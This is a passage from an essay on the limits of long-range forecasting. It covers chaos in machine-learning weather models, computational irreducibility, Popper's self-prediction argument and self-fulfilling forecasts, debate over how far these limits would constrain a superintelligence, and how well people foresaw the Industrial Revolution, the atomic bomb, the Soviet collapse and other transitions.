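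In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal parameters to fit each case. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state, so you can't tell from a close fit whether the starting state or the model was wrong. Allowing a separate correction to the model for each day cut the error by 87%, but with that much freedom, the model may just be fitting one sequence of weather. Vonich and Hakim now consider their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result uncertain.

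They also ran a stricter test, accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast too. GraphCast's gain from the starting state alone fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. So part of the correction probably did describe the atmosphere better, although both models learned from the same records and may share some errors. The two-week figure is open to doubt, but nobody has shown how to find the better starting states before the weather happens.

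These models, however, do not show the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather that step forward 24 hours at a time and one hour at a time. In the one-hour version, tiny errors grew much as they do in physics-based models, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. They found the same trade-off in a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them about seven times more accurately than one trained on the full data.

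Their explanation is that a model without the small motions can still learn their average effect on the large ones, without inheriting their errors. This also helps explain why today's models can forecast the weather from about 40 years of past data alone, when the earlier estimate was that it would take about 10^30 years. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a past day that closely matched the present one. A proof that something is unpredictable may apply only to one method of prediction, so it is worth checking the assumptions of any such proof about superintelligence.

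Forecasters can predict broad patterns further ahead than daily weather. The European weather centre ECMWF reported that it could predict sea temperatures linked to El Niño months ahead and, in 2013, a large pattern of tropical rainfall about 27 days ahead. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly varying parts of the weather. They report that it beats ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

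Running a detailed model for longer does not achieve the same thing. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI models over a simulated year, and some became numerically unstable, drifted or stopped reproducing the seasons.

### Processes without a shortcut

An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without working out its position on every day in between. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many other processes allow no such shortcut, and that the only way to learn what one of them will do after a million steps is to carry out every step. He called these processes computationally irreducible.

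This limit is about speed. A forecaster can still run the steps early, as weather services do, if their computer is faster than the process. No faster computer is available when the process already runs on the fastest hardware. Someone with the complete program of a superhuman machine running on that hardware could not forecast its decisions in time, just as a person with pencil and paper would fall behind Deep Blue. A superintelligence would have the same trouble with a rival as fast as itself.

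Wolfram's main examples were cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black and white cells that change colour in steps, with each cell's next colour depending on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The automaton he numbered 110 can perform any computation an ordinary computer can, so no general shortcut exists for predicting it.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that such systems can still be predictable in outline. They looked for a simpler rule that works on a blurred version of the row. According to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), applying the simpler rule to a blurred starting row must give the same picture as running the original automaton and blurring the result. Israeli and Goldenfeld found rules that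 pass this test for several complicated automata, including number 110.

Automaton 146 gives an example that can be checked by hand. A cell is black at the next step if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. From a random start, this produces an irregular pattern. The pattern can also be described more coarsely, by dividing the row into blocks of three cells and recording, at every third step, only which blocks are solid black.

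Three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row one step earlier. Those five need seven the step before, and the seven need nine. So a block is solid black only if it and both its neighbours were solid black three steps earlier. Anyone can use this rule to predict that a stretch of 11 solid blocks will shrink to 9, then 7, and so on until none are left after 18 steps, without calculating what any other cell does.

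In this example, once the solid blocks have gone, the forecast is always "no solid blocks", which is correct but omits the complicated pattern that remains. Physics has more useful cases. *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of each of the roughly 10^25 air molecules in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet the room's temperature and pressure are easy to forecast.

Forecasters can't choose which features of a system will be predictable in this way. Israeli and Goldenfeld could search for simpler rules because they knew the exact rule of each automaton. Nobody has an exact rule for a society, let alone one transformed by superhuman minds, and the features that stay predictable may not be the ones people care about. Still, the result shows that some features of the future may be predictable even if its details are unknowable.

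### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Boffetta and colleagues assume that the forecaster is outside the system, explicitly to avoid the problem of self-prediction. Forecasters of human history can't avoid this problem, because what people learn, including from forecasts, affects what happens next.

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, he reasoned, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what science will discover, because anyone who knew today what we will discover tomorrow would have discovered it today. He extended the claim about discoveries to machines, arguing that no scientific predictor of any kind can predict its own future results.

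Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with a conversation in the Old Stone Age. A forecaster predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is, and the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. The forecaster has now invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody can invent it later.

The example is convincing, but it covers only the content of an invention. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads without knowing what it would be. Modern forecasters do something similar when they extrapolate the falling cost of a technology without knowing which improvements will lower it. The Stone Age forecaster would still have missed everything that depends on the invention being a wheel, such as the potter's wheel and the need for roads.

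Popper's conclusion is also stronger than his premises allow. If knowledge influences history strongly but not completely, some things will remain predictable despite new discoveries. For example, the number of 30-year-olds in a country 20 years from now depends mostly on how many 10-year-olds live there today. Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. He was attacking theorists who claimed to have found laws governing the whole of history.

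The argument doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence and applied just as well in 1800, so it can't show that the arrival of greater-than-human minds would be a special barrier to forecasting. It does suggest that such minds could make forecasting harder. If machines made a century's worth of discoveries in ten years, the inventions that a forecaster can't describe would start to matter ten times sooner. This supports the mild form of the unknowability claim.

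By Popper's argument, no forecaster can predict its own discoveries, but it may be able to predict another's. A chemistry teacher, for example, can predict what a class will find in an experiment. A superintelligence might likewise foresee much of what human scientists would discover, but it could not predict its own next discovery.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can also make it false. Suppose a pollster correctly judges that a candidate would win 54% of the vote if nobody published a poll. After the pollster publishes this figure, some supporters decide their candidate is safe and stay at home, and the candidate gets 53.2%. Lowering the forecast to 53.2% doesn't fix the problem, because supporters will react differently to the new figure.

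Two papers showed in 1954 that this doesn't follow: Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, on elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, on economics. Let *p* be the published forecast and *f*(*p*) the result after people react to it. The forecast comes true if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of *f*.

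A fixed point must exist if a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result. A forecast of 0% can't be too high, since no candidate gets less than 0%, and a forecast of 100% can't be too low. As the forecast rises smoothly from 0% to 100%, it must at some point equal the result. In the pollster's case, suppose the candidate loses 0.2 points for every point the forecast is above 50%. Then *f*(*p*) = 54 − 0.2(*p* − 50), and setting this equal to *p* gives 53.3%, which is the share the candidate gets if the pollster publishes that forecast.

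The proof shows only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the pollster has to know how voters would react to every possible forecast, which is usually harder than predicting how they will vote. A more intelligent forecaster could have an advantage here.

Someone determined to prove a forecaster wrong can do the opposite of whatever he announces. If he says she will turn left, she turns right, and vice versa. Her reaction jumps from one extreme to the other, so the condition for a fixed point (a forecast that stays true after she hears it) doesn't hold, and no announcement can be correct, even from a superintelligence. This limit applies only to forecasts she hears, so a superintelligence could still write down the correct answer and keep it hidden from her.

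There may also be several correct forecasts. Suppose a trusted forecaster announces that 5% of a bank's customers will withdraw their money this week, and so only 5% do. If the forecaster had announced 90%, many more customers would have panicked and 90% would have withdrawn. Either forecast would have come true, so the facts about the bank don't determine which one to publish, and the forecaster's choice decides the outcome. An agent that understood people's reactions well enough to make accurate public predictions about them would therefore have considerable power over them.

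### How much the limits would hold back a superintelligence

Several writers have used these limits to argue that a superintelligence would be less powerful than many people expect. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. No machine can play noughts and crosses better than most adults, but a machine can play chess much better than the best humans. In pinball, no player can plan beyond a few bounces, so a machine could outplay people only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board. How far a superintelligence would outperform us therefore depends on which of these games real tasks resemble.

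The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman compared long-term tasks to pinball. As AI Impacts summarises their argument, detailed prediction works over short periods, where extra intelligence helps a lot, but over long periods even the best decision-makers rely on rules of thumb. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose work has longer horizons. They concluded that people using specialised AI systems could compete with a superintelligence at tasks such as running a company.

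AI Impacts replied that this conclusion goes too far. Finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult, and intelligence still gives some advantage in a chaotic world. A simpler explanation for the Swedish data is that chief executives need other qualities, such as charisma, and few people have all of them. The data also cover only the human range, so they are weak evidence about minds far outside it. AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap in skill may be smaller than people expect, but not that it is close to zero.

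Even a small advantage in forecasting can be decisive if an agent can use it often. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 independent bets of equal size at even odds, with a 52% chance of winning each. It can expect 5,200 wins and 4,800 losses, a lead of 400. Luck would typically move that lead by about 100 either way, so the agent is almost certain to finish ahead. This doesn't apply to decisions an agent makes only once, where Barak and Edelman's argument is more plausible.

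Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses limits on prediction to dispute the intelligence explosion. He treats an intelligent system as one that starts with some beliefs and updates them correctly as data arrive. The system could calculate its updates more accurately until they are exact, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting beliefs, since any reason for changing them would have to come from data. Only the amount of data has no upper bound, and the system can't get more data just by thinking.

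Benthall is right that a mind can't learn everything about the world by rewriting its own code. But this limit only matters for systems near it, and he doesn't estimate how far today's systems are from perfect updating. Weather forecasting suggests that the distance can be large, since machine-learning models overtook the best physics-based ones on many measures by making better use of records that meteorologists already had. Benthall rejects Bostrom's scenario in his abstract but admits in the body that his argument is not decisive.

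AI Impacts also argues that chaos limits how well people can be predicted. Groups of neurons can be chaotic, typically on a timescale of less than a second, so even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon behave differently from the original. A superintelligence therefore might not be able to manipulate people by testing thousands of sentences on a simulation of them. This rules out at most one method of manipulation, since advertisers and swindlers already influence people by knowing how they usually respond, without simulating their brains. AI Impacts accepts that some human behaviour is predictable, and that it hasn't checked its view against what is known about brainwashing.

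All these arguments concern what a superintelligence could foresee, but an agent that can keep acting doesn't need to foresee everything. AI Impacts points out that people could partly control the weather without being able to forecast it far ahead, if they adjusted their interventions every day. If errors again double every two days, an error left alone for a month grows by a factor of about 33,000, but one that the agent measures and corrects every day grows by only about 40% between corrections. Expert pinball players similarly keep errors from building up by catching the ball on a flipper before each shot.

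This partly reverses the effect of chaos on forecasts of such an agent. Forecasters couldn't predict its daily corrections, because those would depend on disturbances nobody can foresee. But if they knew which result the agent was trying to maintain, and that it could maintain it, they could predict that result far beyond the forecast horizon of the system without the agent. The usual limits would still apply to everything the agent left alone.

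## Did people foresee earlier great transitions?

Yampolskiy argues from historical gaps, using the example of people in the tenth century, who could not have foreseen the methods of the twentieth. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives a more concrete example of someone trying to cool a house in the eleventh century. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. We may be equally unable to recognise the methods of a mind that knows things we don't.

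The argument is convincing about methods but much less so about results. In the thirteenth century, the English friar Roger Bacon described ships without rowers, carriages without animals and machines that fly, centuries before anyone could build them. He had no workable design for any of them, and he believed that the ancients had already built most of them, so he wasn't exactly forecasting.

The argument also fails to separate the effect of a transition from the effect of time. Forecasting a thousand years ahead is hard even without a great transition, so a fair test needs a thousand years without one for comparison. A Roman farmer who forecast that people would still plough with animals a thousand years later would have been right, while a farmer in the year 1000 who made the same forecast for 2000 would have been wrong about most of the world's rich countries. This supports the mild form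 of the unknowability claim.

Forecasts that people wrote down shortly before a transition are better evidence. We can judge them on direction (whether the forecaster expected that kind of change at all), on timing, and on consequences (what the forecaster thought the world would be like afterwards).

### Farming and industry

Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, ranks the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution as the two greatest transformations of human society since hunter-gatherer days. Farming began more than 10,000 years ago, about twice as long ago as writing, so no forecasts survive from before it and nobody can say whether anyone foresaw it. The Industrial Revolution is the only transition of this size with forecasts to examine, and the best economists of the time got it wrong.

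Wrigley writes that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo were unaware of the Industrial Revolution and all dismissed the possibility of one. They reasoned that all production needs labour, capital and land, and that the supply of land is fixed. Nearly everything people made came from plants or animals. Making more cloth required more pasture for sheep, and making more iron required more forest for charcoal. Industries therefore competed for land, so growth in one made growth in the others harder.

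Ricardo thought growth would end as farming spread to worse land, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a farm worker needs 4 sacks of grain a year to live, and produces 10 sacks on the best land, 8 on the next best, then 6, then 4. While there is enough of the best land, each worker yields a profit of 6 sacks. As the population grows, farmers move on to worse land, where the profit per worker falls to 4, then 2, then nothing. Profits also fall on the better land, because farmers compete for it and landowners can charge the difference as rent. Once profits are close to zero, nobody has a reason to invest, and growth stops. Ricardo thought better techniques could delay this but not prevent it.

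In his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus started with 7 million people in Britain and supposed that the population, if unchecked, would double every 25 years, while the food supply would grow in each period by at most enough for another 7 million. After a century there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million. He expected hunger, disease and late marriage to hold the population down to what the land could feed. Britain had about 37 million people in 1901, so he was roughly right about the number, although his starting figure was well below the true one. He was quite wrong about how they would live, since real wages had more than doubled by then and Britain imported much of its food.

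The argument failed because coal supplied heat without needing land to grow fuel. By 1850, getting as much heat from wood as people were getting from coal would have required a forest larger than England and Wales. The economists knew about coal, and Smith noted that British manufacturers had settled mainly where they could get it, but the economists didn't see that coal removed the limit on which their forecast depended. Wrigley (2003), in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*, finds it ironic that Malthus published his essay at the time and in the country in which its argument was ceasing to apply.

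People at the time can't fairly be blamed for missing the change, because growth barely rose. Wrigley cites estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that British output per head grew by 0.31% a year between 1700 and 1760, and by 0.35% a year between 1780 and 1801. Over twenty years, the first rate adds 6.4% and the second 7.2%. Even with modern statistics, nobody could have told so small a difference from the effect of good and bad harvests. At the higher rate, output per head would have taken about 200 years to double.

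Smith also had a sensible precedent in the Netherlands, whose path he thought Britain was following. By Wrigley's figures, about 40% of English workers were in farming in 1800, the same share as in the Netherlands in the 1670s. The Dutch had been the richest people in Europe, but their economy stagnated in the eighteenth century, and the share of them living in towns fell from 33.9% to 29.5%. A forecaster who relied on the closest precedent would have expected Britain to stall too.

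Historians disagree about how much the economists noticed. According to *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth*, they lived just before or during the Industrial Revolution and could hardly help being impressed by the changes around them. This is compatible with Wrigley's account, since they could have noticed growth and still expected it to end. Wrigley thinks the real puzzle of the period is why growth, once it began, did not stop as it always had before.

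The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, expected human progress to continue. He wrote his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* in 1793 and 1794 while hiding from the revolutionary government, and died before it was published. He predicted that the same land would feed more people with less labour, that medicine would keep lengthening life, and that slavery and colonial rule would end. He also foresaw Malthus's objection that population would outgrow the food supply, and answered that people would choose to have fewer children long before that happened. Malthus wrote his essay partly to refute him.

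Condorcet was right about the direction of change, and he predicted birth rates far better than Malthus did, but he gave no dates. He expected inequality between nations to disappear, but over the next century and a half the richest countries pulled much further ahead of the poorest. His forecast rested on a general confidence in knowledge rather than on anything he had noticed about coal or steam, so a cautious reader in 1795 had little reason to prefer it to Smith's.

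### The atomic bomb

Scientists argued about atomic energy for almost forty years before they could release it. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces the argument to the first years of the twentieth century, when the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might only need a detonator. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky called the release of atomic energy inevitable, but said it might come soon or take a century. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected travel to the Moon to come first.

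The most famous forecast is in a novel, *The World Set Free* (Wells 1914), which describes atomic engines, atomic bombs and a war that destroys the world's great cities. Wells dedicated the novel to a book by Soddy.

| Event | Date in the novel | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist first releases atomic energy | 1933 | Two chemists discovered fission in December 1938 |
| Atomic engines enter industry | 1953 | The first atomic power station to supply a public grid opened in 1954 |
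| Countries use atomic bombs in a world war | 1956 | The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 |

The dates are impressive, but Wells got the order wrong, since the bomb came before the power station. He was also wrong about the consequences. In the novel, cars with atomic engines replace alcohol-fuelled ones within three years, and the war leads to a world government. In a 1921 preface he called himself "rather a slow prophet", because war aeroplanes had arrived about twenty years before he expected them. He suspected that he dated events too late partly to keep them believable to readers and partly to hedge.

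On 11 September 1933, at a meeting in Leicester, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" because the experiments used far more energy than they released. His colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy), but only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the experimenters were putting in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

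Reports of Rutherford's prediction differ. Badash and colleagues quote him as saying that nobody could use atomic energy "with our present knowledge", which was true. In his 1939 biography, he says that people were "not likely ever" to control it to a commercially valuable extent, which proved false within about twenty years. He was less sure in private, and around 1930 had told a senior defence official that experiments of this kind might one day matter to the country's defence.

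The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper. He recalls in *England 1933* that he was crossing a London street when he thought of a way around Rutherford's calculation. If an element's atoms split when hit by a neutron and each released two more, those two neutrons would split two more atoms, releasing four neutrons, and so on. The reaction would supply every neutron after the first. The number of splits doubles at each step, so about 81 steps would be enough to reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

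Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium, because an error in the published mass of helium made beryllium atoms seem heavy enough to fall apart. He patented the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he had read in Wells's novel what such a reaction could do. Physicists were unenthusiastic. In the last days of 1938, after another element had failed, he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

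That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium atom had split in two, and that each split released about 200 million electronvolts. Szilard cancelled his request within weeks. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, he remembers saying to himself, "H.G. Wells, here we come!"

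The discovery of fission astonished almost everyone else. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, contrasts it with the neutrino and the Higgs boson, which physicists had predicted long before they found them. Yet physicists already had measurements showing that splitting a heavy atom would release energy. Badash and colleagues explain that nobody was prepared to believe that a large piece could come off an atom, because only small ones had in the previous four decades. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that uranium might break into several large fragments, but nobody, including her, followed it up.

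So people publicly debated the direction of change for decades, but the discovery that made it possible surprised even the experts. We would expect this from Popper's argument. Rutherford and Ricardo both treated the known methods as the only ones. Rutherford's calculation was correct for every process he knew about, as Ricardo's was for an economy that ran on plants.

Physicists recognised the importance of nuclear fission very quickly after its discovery. J. Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" to a colleague that fission was impossible, but he saw the evidence a few hours later and was soon talking about bombs. *Nuclear Fission*, a review article from April 1940, reports that within the first few weeks of 1939 many physicists felt pretty sure that this was the year's most important discovery.

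People still disagreed about what it would take to build an atomic bomb and what one could do. Badash and colleagues report that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country", because it needed uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the rest. Szilard thought a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane but could go by boat. A *New York Times* reporter wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole 100 miles wide. Bohr was the closest on cost, since the United States eventually spent about two billion dollars.

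In March 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need at least about 600 grams of pure uranium-235. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, roughly 80 times as much. But others had been thinking in tons, and the memorandum Frisch and Peierls sent to the British government persuaded it that a bomb was possible during the war. They predicted the bomb's consequences more accurately. Five years before anyone had such a weapon, they wrote that no shelter would withstand it, that wind would spread its radioactivity and kill civilians, and that the only effective defence would be the threat to reply with the same weapon.

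The Franck Report, written in June 1945 by scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb project, tried to forecast the bomb's political effects. It argued that secrecy could not protect the American lead, and that an arms race would begin in earnest as soon as the United States revealed the bomb. The length of that lead was the only question on which several forecasters gave dates.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time until a Soviet bomb |
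|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's scientific advisers | September 1944 | Three or four years for any capable country |
| Franck Report | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the American head start |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project | 1945 | Up to twenty years |
| US intelligence | July 1949 | One year at the earliest, most probably four |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The CIA repeated the intelligence estimate on 20 September, three weeks after the test had made it obsolete. The scientists did well because they reasoned that the hardest thing to discover was that a bomb could work, and Hiroshima had already shown this. Groves based his forecast on the belief that the Soviet Union had little good uranium ore and weak industry. Soviet spies also saved the Soviet program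 some time, so the scientists may have been slightly lucky.

Forecasts of the longer-term consequences were much less accurate. In 1960, the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. No country has used one in war since 1945. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission in the 1950s, often said that atomic electricity would be too cheap to meter. Szilard had told him in January 1939 that he didn't expect atomic power to pay.

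### The collapse of the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and several people had predicted it. Andrei Amalrik, a Soviet dissident, asked in the title of his 1970 essay whether the country would survive until 1984. He expected a rigid government to blunder into a long war with China, after which the non-Russian republics would break away. They did, but seven years later than his title suggests and without a war with China.

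Emmanuel Todd, a French demographer in his twenties, published *La chute finale* ("The Final Fall") in 1976. He had noticed that Soviet infant mortality was rising, which rarely happens in an industrial country at peace, and that the government then stopped publishing the figures. He expected the Soviet system to fall within ten to thirty years, and it fell after fifteen. His forecast is the best of the group because it rested on evidence that others could check. Demographers later attributed part of the increase to better recording of deaths in Central Asia, so some of that evidence was weaker than it looked.

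Another French scholar, Hélène Carrère d'Encausse, predicted in 1978 that nationalism would break up the Soviet Union. She thought the main pressure would come from the fast-growing Muslim population of Central Asia. Instead, the Baltic republics were the first to push for independence, Ukraine and Russia completed the breakup, and the Central Asian republics were among the last to leave.

Critics have been harsh on mainstream analysts. Berkowitz and Richelson's *The CIA Vindicated* quotes Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan as saying that the CIA had failed in its "single, overriding defining mission". Moynihan had some right to complain, because he had suggested in 1979 that the Soviet Union might break up during the 1980s. However, historian Marc Trachtenberg's *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) questions the common view that economists and the CIA failed to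 see where the Soviet economy was heading.

The defence is strong on the economy. Berkowitz and Richelson report that by the mid-1980s, American intelligence agencies took it for granted that Soviet growth had slowed to mediocre rates, and in some years to almost nothing. Analysts also wondered whether the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, could carry out reforms without losing control. In April 1991 the CIA warned that hardliners might try to seize power, and they tried that August.

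Many countries have stagnated for decades without breaking up, however, so even an analyst who understood the economy perfectly could have given a break-up a low probability. Suppose that in 1985 one analyst gave it 5% and another 50%. On the Brier measure, where lower is better, the first scores 0.90 and the second 0.25. But suppose both had given the same probabilities for twenty similar countries, and one of the twenty broke up. The first analyst would average about 0.05 and the second 0.25, so we can't tell from a single event which of them had the better judgement.

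*Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran's article about the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, explains why such collapses surprise even the people who take part in them. People who hate a government may hide it until enough others are protesting. Suppose the first of ten citizens will protest alone, the second will join if one other person is protesting, the third if two are, and so on. All ten end up protesting. But if the second citizen waits for two others instead of one, the first protests alone and nobody joins. To predict the outcome, a forecaster would have to know almost exactly how many protesters each person was waiting for, and people had good reason to lie about that.

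Kuran cites a survey of East Germans taken a few months after their revolution. Only 5% said they had expected it a year earlier, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. Since people tend to remember having known things all along, the true share who expected it may have been smaller.

### Famines that did not come

Forecasters have also announced transitions that never happened. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was lost. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. Famines killed several million people in that decade, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere, far fewer than he predicted. The world's average food supply per person rose.

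Ehrlich's population figures were fairly accurate. He noted that the population was doubling about every 35 years, and it doubled again in a little over 40. He was wrong about food. Plant breeders had developed short, sturdy wheat that could carry much heavier heads of grain when farmers gave it fertiliser, and India had already imported thousands of tons of the seed. India's wheat harvest rose from about 11 million tonnes in 1967 to more than 16 million in 1968, the year the book came out.

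Like Malthus, Ehrlich projected a fast-growing population against a food supply he thought people couldn't expand quickly enough, and both wrote just as people were finding ways to expand it. Ehrlich had less excuse, because he could have known about the new wheat. His defenders say that alarm about population helped pay for family planning and farm research, and so prevented some of the deaths. That may be partly true, but the decisive breeding work began in the 1940s. The defence also contradicts Ehrlich's own claim that no crash programme could prevent the famines.

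### The forecasts nobody remembers

Wells, Todd and Condorcet are famous because they were right about something important. Thousands of other people made similar forecasts, and hardly anyone reads the ones that failed. Suppose 200 writers each predict a different upheaval, and each has a 2% chance of being right. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. Anyone who succeeds will seem to have had foresight, even if all 200 were guessing.

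Some failed predictions are still on record. In *A Test of the News* (1920), the journalists Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz counted 91 times in the two years after the Russian Revolution when the *New York Times* reported that the Soviet government was about to fall or had already fallen. Someone who predicts a collapse often enough will eventually do so just before it happens. H. G. Wells admitted that in *The World Set Free* "the misses in the story far outnumber the hits". In an earlier book, he wrote that he couldn't imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking.

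People also remember spectacular errors. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy as "moonshine" is famous only because atomic energy turned out to work, and nobody quotes the physicists who correctly dismissed other schemes. Collections of such errors make experts look too cautious, and collections of successful prophecies make visionaries look too wise, so neither shows how often either group is right.

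Wells's forecast helped to cause what it described, so the atomic bomb was not an independent test of it. Szilard kept his patent secret because he had read Wells's novel, and he went on to press the American government to take fission seriously.

The CIA has released more than 450 of its formal estimates on the Soviet Union and international communism, so historians can check what its analysts wrote without relying on anyone's memory. But many of those estimates give no probability or deadline. To learn how often long-range forecasters succeed, someone has to collect their forecasts without knowing which came true, and then score them all.

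## How accurate have technology forecasts ten or more years ahead been?

Several people have collected old technology forecasts and counted both the hits and the misses. The share they judged correct ranges from 3% to 86%, and much of that variation comes from how they interpreted the forecasts and which ones they counted.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed the studies he could find on how often forecasts made at least ten years ahead come true. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises.

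### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many forecasters never said exactly what would happen. In 1964, a panel of experts expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast would have to be. They also expected a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the second forecast came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

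Even some of his examples of precise forecasts are debatable. One from 1977 put the average fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon. That was right for new cars sold in 2000, which averaged about 28, but all the cars on the road averaged only about 22.

Some forecasts are hard to check because nobody recorded the facts needed to judge them. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Researchers whom Muehlhauser commissioned to check it found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they had to estimate it from other years.

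Old forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and words like "likely" can mean very different things, so scorers can't check their calibration.

A hit rate also depends on how hard the questions were, and anyone can get a high one by forecasting only the obvious. Scorers can correct for this by comparing forecasts with a baseline, which is easy for population. In 1980, a forecaster expected the world's population to grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion. If growth had continued at the previous decade's rate of about 2% a year, the population would have reached about 6.7 billion (4.1 × 1.02^25), so the forecast was closer than the trend. Scorers have no such baseline for most inventions, because there is no yearly series to extend and nobody asked informed people at the time what they expected.

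Most forecasters had little reason to be careful, since even the sponsors of the most famous long-range studies never went back to check them, as far as Muehlhauser could tell. Some institutions also don't treat accuracy as the main aim. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), for example, describes it as desirable but not always necessary for a successful forecast.

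When one method does better than another, the reason is often unclear. People who extrapolate trends tend to choose questions that have trends, and those questions may be easier. Today's forecasters may also have training that earlier ones lacked, in which case we can learn less about them from the old record. Muehlhauser thinks the psychologist Philip Tetlock's tournaments, in which people gave probabilities for political events, come closest to avoiding all these problems, but most of the questions that had been resolved when he wrote were about events less than ten years ahead.

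### The Delphi study of 1964

The forecasts about weather and data storage come from a study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used the Delphi method, which Helmer and his colleagues had developed to combine expert opinions without a meeting, because people in meetings may defer to whoever is most senior or talks most.

Gordon and Helmer sent questionnaires to six panels, on subjects such as automation, space travel and scientific breakthroughs. Members of the breakthroughs panel first listed breakthroughs they thought possible in the next fifty years. Each member then estimated the year by which each breakthrough was as likely as not to have happened. The organisers told everyone the median answer and the range containing the middle half of the answers, and asked members outside that range for their reasons. They shared these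 reasons anonymously so that members could revise their estimates. The process took four rounds.

The dates for the weather forecasts and the data store are ranges that cover the middle half of the panel's estimates. A quarter of the panel expected reliable weather forecasts before 1972, and another quarter after 1988. If the spread of opinion had matched the real uncertainty, about half of all the developments should have arrived outside their ranges, so a scorer who counts every such arrival as a failed forecast is too strict.

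Agreement among experts does not guarantee accuracy, because they may share the same mistake. The feedback also encourages people to move towards the median, whether or not it is accurate. The panel's median date was in the early 1970s for automatic translation and in the mid-1980s for controlled fusion power. Good automatic translation took about four decades longer, and no power station runs on fusion yet.

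### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

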